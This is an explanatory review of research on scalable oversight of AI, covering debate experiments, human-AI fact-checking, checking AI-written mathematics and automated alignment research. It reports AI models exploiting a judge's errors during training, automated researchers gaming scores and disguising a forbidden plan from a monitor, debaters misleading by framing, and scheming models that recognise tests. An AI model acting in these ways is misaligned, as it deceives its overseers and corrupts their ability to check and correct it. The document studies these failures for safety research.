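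AI judges benefited less consistently. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that helps people will also work when a cheaper model replaces them.

### When is a critic worth listening to?

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. One copy of the stronger model wrote and defended a solution, and another copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser that defended its own solution, which is a fairer comparison than an adviser forced to defend a wrong answer.

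Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, neither was true. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the disagreement instead of testing it. A manager would make the same mistake by reading that the queue forms outside the doctors' rooms, noting that opinions differ, and approving the plan without checking where the queue forms.

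Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. So one independent critique may be nearly as good as a full debate for reaching a single verdict, and it would take less work. But five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and all the judges were AI systems. People might benefit more from a reply, especially if they misunderstood the first message.

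### Combining people's verdicts with a model's

People and AI can also divide the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker and ordinary human raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their answers were scored against verdicts from high-quality human raters. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The ordinary raters, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

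Having people judge every sentence would therefore have made the results worse, but having them judge only the sentences with low confidence scores improved the results. The researchers had the fact-checker judge each sentence up to 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence score. On the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people only those sentences, about 15% of the set, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

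The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing them the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than with no help at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns of this over-reliance, where a rater given the answer and a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. In the experiment, showing people only search results and quotations from web pages worked better. Individual accuracy then rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and didn't fall on the others. With this help, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time.

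Some of that last gain may have come from practice. The people who saw the quotations took part later than those in the first experiment, and some had done the task before. In an even later round, raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across the whole set. By then the quotations gave no significant benefit, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate, which suggests that assistance suited to beginners can hinder experienced raters.

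Jain and colleagues also showed some raters one written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This short debate neither helped nor hurt, and the raters may have ignored it. These results don't contradict those of Carro and colleagues, because Jain's raters could look things up for themselves and neither argument included a rebuttal to the other.

Someone judging the clinic plan would do better to ask the AI system for the relevant appointment records than for its opinion of the plan. Letting the AI handle the cases where it is confident would be riskier. The confidence scores of Jain's fact-checker roughly matched its accuracy, but the researchers could confirm this only because they had a verdict for every sentence, and nobody has a similar record for clinic plans.

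### Several specialists, none of whom can judge the whole

Sometimes no single person knows enough to judge an answer, but several people can each rule out some possibilities. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

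Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one option. The researchers then count how often the AI system avoided the ruled-out option. If this share is q, the estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

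With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out, so a system that picks that option 10% of the time must be wrong about 30% of the time.

Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer would, so at 70% accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes nearly four times as many. When Yin and colleagues used enough "no" answers on standard benchmarks, their estimates came within about four points of the accuracy they calculated from the full answer keys. However, they generated the "no" answers from the keys instead of asking specialists, so the tests don't show how often specialists would wrongly rule something out.

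The formula needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit open-ended problems. The clinic could still use the idea without the formula. A nurse could reject a plan that needs more staff than the clinic has, a pharmacist could reject an unsafe change to repeat prescriptions, and the accountant could reject a plan that the clinic can't afford. If none of them rejects a plan, they have noticed no flaws in their own fields, but the plan may still fail to shorten the nine o'clock queue.

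### Arguments too long to check and judges with blind spots

A debate can fail even when the honest side knows that something is wrong. Suppose an AI system defends the clinic plan with a computer simulation based on 200 assumptions, one of which is badly wrong. If the opponent can identify the bad assumption, the manager only has to check that one. Otherwise, a manager who checks ten assumptions at random has a 5% chance of including it. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when its conclusion is false but neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate the error.

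One reply, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in 2025, changes the opponent's task. One system splits its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true. The first system then has to dispute one of the estimates, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. This lets the opponent express doubt without finding the exact error. The case for this protocol is mainly theoretical so far.

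Debate also has trouble with judges who repeatedly make the same mistake. If managers tend to overrate new technology, a system can gain an advantage by steering the argument towards touchscreens. Voudouris and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, argued in 2026 that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that varied juries might reduce the risk. Carro's experiments with AI juries offer some support. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied judges, but not in panels made up of copies of one model. The varied judges differed in both the underlying model and the personas the researchers gave them, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

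Training a model on a judge's verdicts can make those verdicts less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to solve mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's answers, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic also took part in the training, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the model solved more problems. But the researchers had to constrain the model and the critic, because otherwise the critic was liable to learn to exploit the judge.

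*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that true evidence can mislead through its framing, so a debater may not need to say anything false. For example, they could correctly report that the clinic's average wait fell by ten minutes but leave out that the longest waits got longer. An opponent can supply the missing fact, but the judge still has to see why it matters.

People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore uses two error rates for each round of checking, one for how often the check itself would pass a false claim and one for how often the person does the check wrongly. If these rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 30% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 3% of the time. If a manager misreads the appointment book the same way every time, the rounds aren't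 independent, and repeating the check doesn't help.

### Questions without a known answer

All the accuracy figures above depend on somebody having the right answer or, as with the programming problems, a set of tests. Evidence is missing for work whose quality no test or answer key can settle. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic could expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal or an inconsistency in a piece of writing.

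Carro and colleagues explain that researchers avoid subjective questions because an experiment could show that a debate changed people's minds, but not that it improved their judgement. The one exception they mention among earlier debate experiments is their own *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), in which four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether advanced AI is a threat to humanity.

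In that experiment, a model won by persuading the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment had no human judges and didn't measure accuracy. The researchers first asked each model for its view several times in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models won more often when they defended the view they had expressed. This fits the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if arguing against one's own stated view counts as lying. It doesn't show that the winning view was better, since a model can be consistently wrong.

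Other results from the experiment give reasons for caution. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge usually favoured whoever spoke second. A separate AI grader rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when they went against the model's own view, so the qualities it rated highly didn't match those that won debates. The judge also tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who was debating, which suggests that its prior opinion strongly influenced its decisions. When the researchers told the models that the judge disagreed with them, the models often chose to defend the judge's view.

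*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate against other forms of scalable oversight for AI agents in everyday use. One alternative to debate is to grade each step of a system's reasoning. This has worked well in mathematics, where people can check individual steps, but in open-ended work by agents, people often don't agree on whether a given step is right.

Researchers could test a task more like the clinic plan without a complete answer key. They could take plans that clinics have already tried, plant a serious flaw in half of them, and divide managers into groups that receive a critique, a debate, the relevant records or no help. They would mainly measure how many flawed plans each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected. The critics and debaters shouldn't know which flaws were planted, or the test would show only that people can follow a reliable tip.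 The managers would also have to agree beforehand on which wait matters.

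## Can people check AI research when no test settles whether it is right?

Researchers work on questions that nobody can answer yet, so there are no known answers to check an AI system's findings against. Even so, developers are giving AI systems a growing share of this work. Some of it is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and an unnoticed mistake there could lead people to trust a dangerous system.

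### Rating an idea before anyone tries it

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and others, 49 researchers and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias. Other experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the AI's ideas higher on average for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested how good the ideas were in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

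| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's early lead was a poor guide to the final result, but not that people had better ideas.

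Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and rated how good the paper would be if it did. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed problems that almost nobody had mentioned earlier, such as missing comparisons with older methods and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas had included evaluations by native speakers or experts, which the researchers replaced with automated ones to save time and money. Leaving out the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusions.

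The average scores for human ideas barely moved on three of the measures, but this doesn't show that experts judge individual ideas well, because an average can be right even when the individual ratings are wrong. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, excitement scores beforehand had a moderately negative correlation with those afterwards. Inconsistent reviewers would explain some of this, because if both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

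The final scores are opinions too, although the reviewers had results to look at. The AI model is also old, and a newer one might propose better ideas, or only ideas that sound better. Ratings of untested ideas can't distinguish the two. A manager comparing clinic plans on paper has the same problem, and would probably learn more by spreading out the morning appointments for a week than by getting another round of ratings.

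### Mathematics with and without a machine check

Mathematics should be the easiest research to check, since a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and cover 372 groups of related results.

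Some of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. People have to check the rest by reading them, and OpenAI warned that some might contain mistakes.

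Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure only counts problems found quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

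Mathematicians have limited time to look for these errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, thought only seven were relevant, and found only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

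Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean version. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, but the computer didn't check the argument that people read in the paper.

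Somebody also has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, and decide whether it matters. This usually takes much less work than checking every line of a long proof. Without Lean, checking a proof can take an enormous amount of work. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, but withheld it while five physicists decided what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

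### Alignment research with a score

Very little alignment research can be checked with anything like Lean, but some of it has benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers at Anthropic. These automated researchers had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information.

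For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour, get a score and try again. On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

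If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one badly designed benchmark.

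The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The agents' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always helped in automated audits that tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

An AI monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these 39 methods became a final result. But the monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed other tricks for the same reasons the agents would.

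Chen and colleagues collected ideas from experienced researchers for seven failures, and the best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error whose standard deviation was two points, the best score would be about five points too high.

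All of this depends on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and even their automated audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions of this more open kind. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, the conference that tested its own reviewers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model is used to. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers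 then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

The graders scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. Without help, the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their hypotheses too early, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. For the question about changes in data, the agent tried six statistics without success and argued that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, the original author who graded this paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

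The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection. The AI reviewers the agents consulted found many of the problems that the human experts did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less, and never started again with a better approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it. But their experiment can't show how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

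The study covered only two questions. The human graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

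I would trust these graders more than most, since they had spent months on the same questions. But this method is hard to use for everyday oversight because it requires somebody who has already done the research, and people want to give AI systems research that nobody has done.

| Research | Main check | Result | What people still had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics | Lean for about 42% of main results, readers for the rest | Three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised early on | Whether the Lean proof matches the paper, and whether the result matters |
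| Chen and colleagues' alignment methods | Hidden benchmarks and automated audits | Improvement on all ten hidden benchmarks | Whether the benchmarks capture the behaviour that matters |
| Kirgis and colleagues' research questions | Experts who had studied the same question | Both papers rejected | Almost everything, including whether the evidence supported the conclusions |

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in the last two rows, so a difference between models can't explain the different results. But the standards were very different, since a training method only had to beat an untrained model, while a paper had to be good enough for a leading conference.

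### How safety research could mislead everyone involved

One proposed plan for keeping AI safe is to have each generation of AI systems do the alignment research for the next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if the AI researchers aren't trying to sabotage anything. They are worried about scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

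1. The research has to produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming. The estimate must be low, and it must be calibrated, so that things given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time.
2. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty.
3. Researchers then have to combine many findings whose errors are correlated.
4. Human judgement about both of these steps is systematically flawed, so some errors will survive review.
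5. Reviewers will find it harder to spot errors in AI research than in human research.
6. Trial and error can't be relied on to expose the remaining errors, because releasing a dangerous system could be catastrophic.

If all of this is right, a large body of research could convince people that a system is safe when it isn't. To avoid this, developers would need AI systems that do well on the hard-to-supervise parts of research the first time.

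The second premise seems hard to deny. A model might answer honestly in a test because it recognises the test, then behave differently when it has access to a company's servers. Someone has to judge how well the test result predicts what the model will do with that access. Chen and colleagues had to make the same kind of judgement when they chose their benchmarks.

There is less direct evidence for the fourth premise. Bowkis and colleagues rely partly on the history of science, where whole fields have held on to bad ideas. Si and colleagues provide a more recent example of a systematic mistake, in which experts overrated the AI's ideas in particular rather than ideas at random. But those ideas were about prompting techniques, which are very different from safety assessments, and neither example shows how large the errors would be.

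Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fifth premise. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, as with the invented clinic plans. AI systems also make strange mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model can see from the filename that it is being tested. Few people would do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

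On the other hand, AI research can be easier to audit than human research in some ways, because an agent can leave a nearly complete log of its work, while a person can't show a reviewer every thought and abandoned draft. Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method before seeing the result, so that it couldn't change its account afterwards. These records only help if developers release them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

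I think the sixth premise is the most important. Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether because later experiments didn't fit it. Alignment researchers can learn from failures too. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days. But users could see that the model was flattering them, whereas a scheming system would try to behave well until misbehaving was worth it, so a good record would be weaker evidence that it was safe. Much of the disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker systems, whose bad behaviour is often obvious.

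### Two findings and one assumption

To see the problem of correlated evidence, suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. They run two tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes both, and a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing each one. The new model passes both.

If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass both only 1% of the time. The probability that this model is scheming is then

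0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.25%.

Now suppose that both tests assume a scheming model can't tell when it is being tested, and that there is an 8% chance this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass both tests. If it is right, the model has about a 2.2% chance of passing each test. A scheming model still passes any one test 10% of the time (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022), so each finding looks as strong as before. But it now passes both about 8% of the time, and the probability that the new model is scheming is about 2%, eight times the first estimate.

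More tests of the same kind hardly help. If the model passed ten, researchers who treated the tests as independent would put the chance of scheming at about one in 40 billion. The correct figure would still be about 2%, because a scheming model that recognises tests would pass all ten. Studying whether the tests are independent would help more. If another experiment reduced the chance that this assumption is wrong from 8% to 1%, two passed tests would bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.26%.

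One sign error affected all three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts, a real case of shared error. Si and colleagues' results show how shared error can also affect statistics. When they treated their 181 reviews of 43 finished projects as independent, human ideas had significantly higher overall scores than AI ideas (p = .01). When they averaged the reviews of each project first, the difference was no longer significant (p = .175). The first test was one-sided, which roughly halves the p-value, but half of .175 is still above the usual .05 threshold. Reviews of the same project tend to agree, so 181 of them contain less information than 181 reviews of different projects. If reviews of the same project correlated at 0.4, the 181 would contain about as much information as 79 independent reviews.

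Si and colleagues knew which reviews belonged together, but the connections between research findings may be hidden. For example, ten papers might use different methods and datasets but all rely on the same theory of how language models work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that findings can also be connected as a group even if no two of them are. If someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one lands and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. So comparing papers in pairs wouldn't necessarily reveal the connection.

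A reviewer could ask an AI system to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but the reviewer would then have to trust the system's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which an agent produces a few new studies that capture what the larger collection found. Researchers could test these studies by seeing how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would show whether the new studies summarize the collection faithfully, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

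### Is research easier to check than to do?

People who are more optimistic about automated alignment research often start with the parts that are easier to check. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that empirical research is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and that automating empirical research could help with the conceptual work. People can inspect an experiment's results and try to repeat them. If AI systems ran many experiments on how to detect deception or improve human judgement, people might be better able to evaluate an abstract argument about safety.

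Chen and colleagues' work supports the first half of this. Their agents made measurable progress on problems that matter, and hidden benchmarks made much of it checkable. The second half would need experiments showing that such progress makes people better at judging research that has no benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues would object that such experiments are often less clear-cut than they look.

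John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can buy research they don't understand. A customer who doesn't know what makes a solution good can't tell a real expert from a convincing fraud, whether the seller is a person or an AI system. One reply is that many inventions were easy to test. For example, passengers can see that an aeroplane flies without understanding aerodynamics.

The reply works when the property people care about shows up in use. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, which any driver could notice, but drivers couldn't see the harm to children's health. Safety is often hard to see in use too, because the customer wants to know what won't happen over many years. Wentworth's doubt seems too strong for a method that makes a model invent fewer facts, which people can measure, but much more convincing for a claim that a model will never turn against its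 developers.

In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered a different possibility, that people may end up deferring to AI systems on questions they can't check themselves. Most patients already can't evaluate a diagnosis, so they rely on the doctor's training and record. Deferring to an AI system would similarly mean checking whether the system deserves trust instead of checking each piece of its work. But a record only covers cases where somebody eventually found out what was right, and a system might do very well on those cases and still have poor judgement on the others.

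### Training on checkable tasks

Developers who want AI systems to judge uncheckable questions well could train them on checkable ones and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably score such designs, but developers could train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and score those predictions. To predict well, the system might have to learn what makes models honest. Or it might learn only how models behave in those tests, including any mistakes the tests share.

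Some people expect that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also make them good at tasks that are hard to check. Models already write well, for example, even though good writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models may have learned it from human feedback rather than from training on mathematics or code. Good writing is therefore not much evidence that skill will spread to tasks that people judge badly.

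The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the transfer from checkable tasks is incomplete so far. Their agents were good at engineering, much of which a computer can check, but bad at deciding whether an experiment was worth running or when to abandon an approach. More reasoning improved the agents' literature reviews and writing, but the agents kept making the same larger mistakes. The experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show what further training on checkable tasks would do, and more capable models have appeared since.

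Chen and colleagues found more encouraging evidence about a different kind of generalisation. Methods that improved scores on several benchmarks for a failure such as deception usually improved scores on a hidden benchmark for it too. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so training on varied tasks may help. But showing that a training method can work on a new measure of the same failure doesn't show that a researcher with good scores on measurable problems will have good judgement on unmeasurable ones. Chen and colleagues also needed the hidden benchmark to know that the methods had generalised, and hard-to-supervise research has no such benchmark.

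Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting partial evidence from tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard, or from research finished after the AI system's training data ends. Si and colleagues' 43 projects could be a model for the second kind of test. An AI system would read each idea and predict how the experiments would turn out, and researchers would compare its predictions with the results and with the experts' early ratings. The test would need new projects, because the system must not have seen the results in training. If a system trained only on checkable tasks clearly predicted the results better than the experts did, that would be good evidence that it had better judgement about research.

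The judgement being tested would still be about prompting experiments that take about 100 hours. Researchers could repeat the test with projects that take a year and see whether the system's advantage shrinks as the wait for results gets longer. They can't run the test on the question of whether a system far more capable than any today would be safe, because they would have to build that system to learn the answer.
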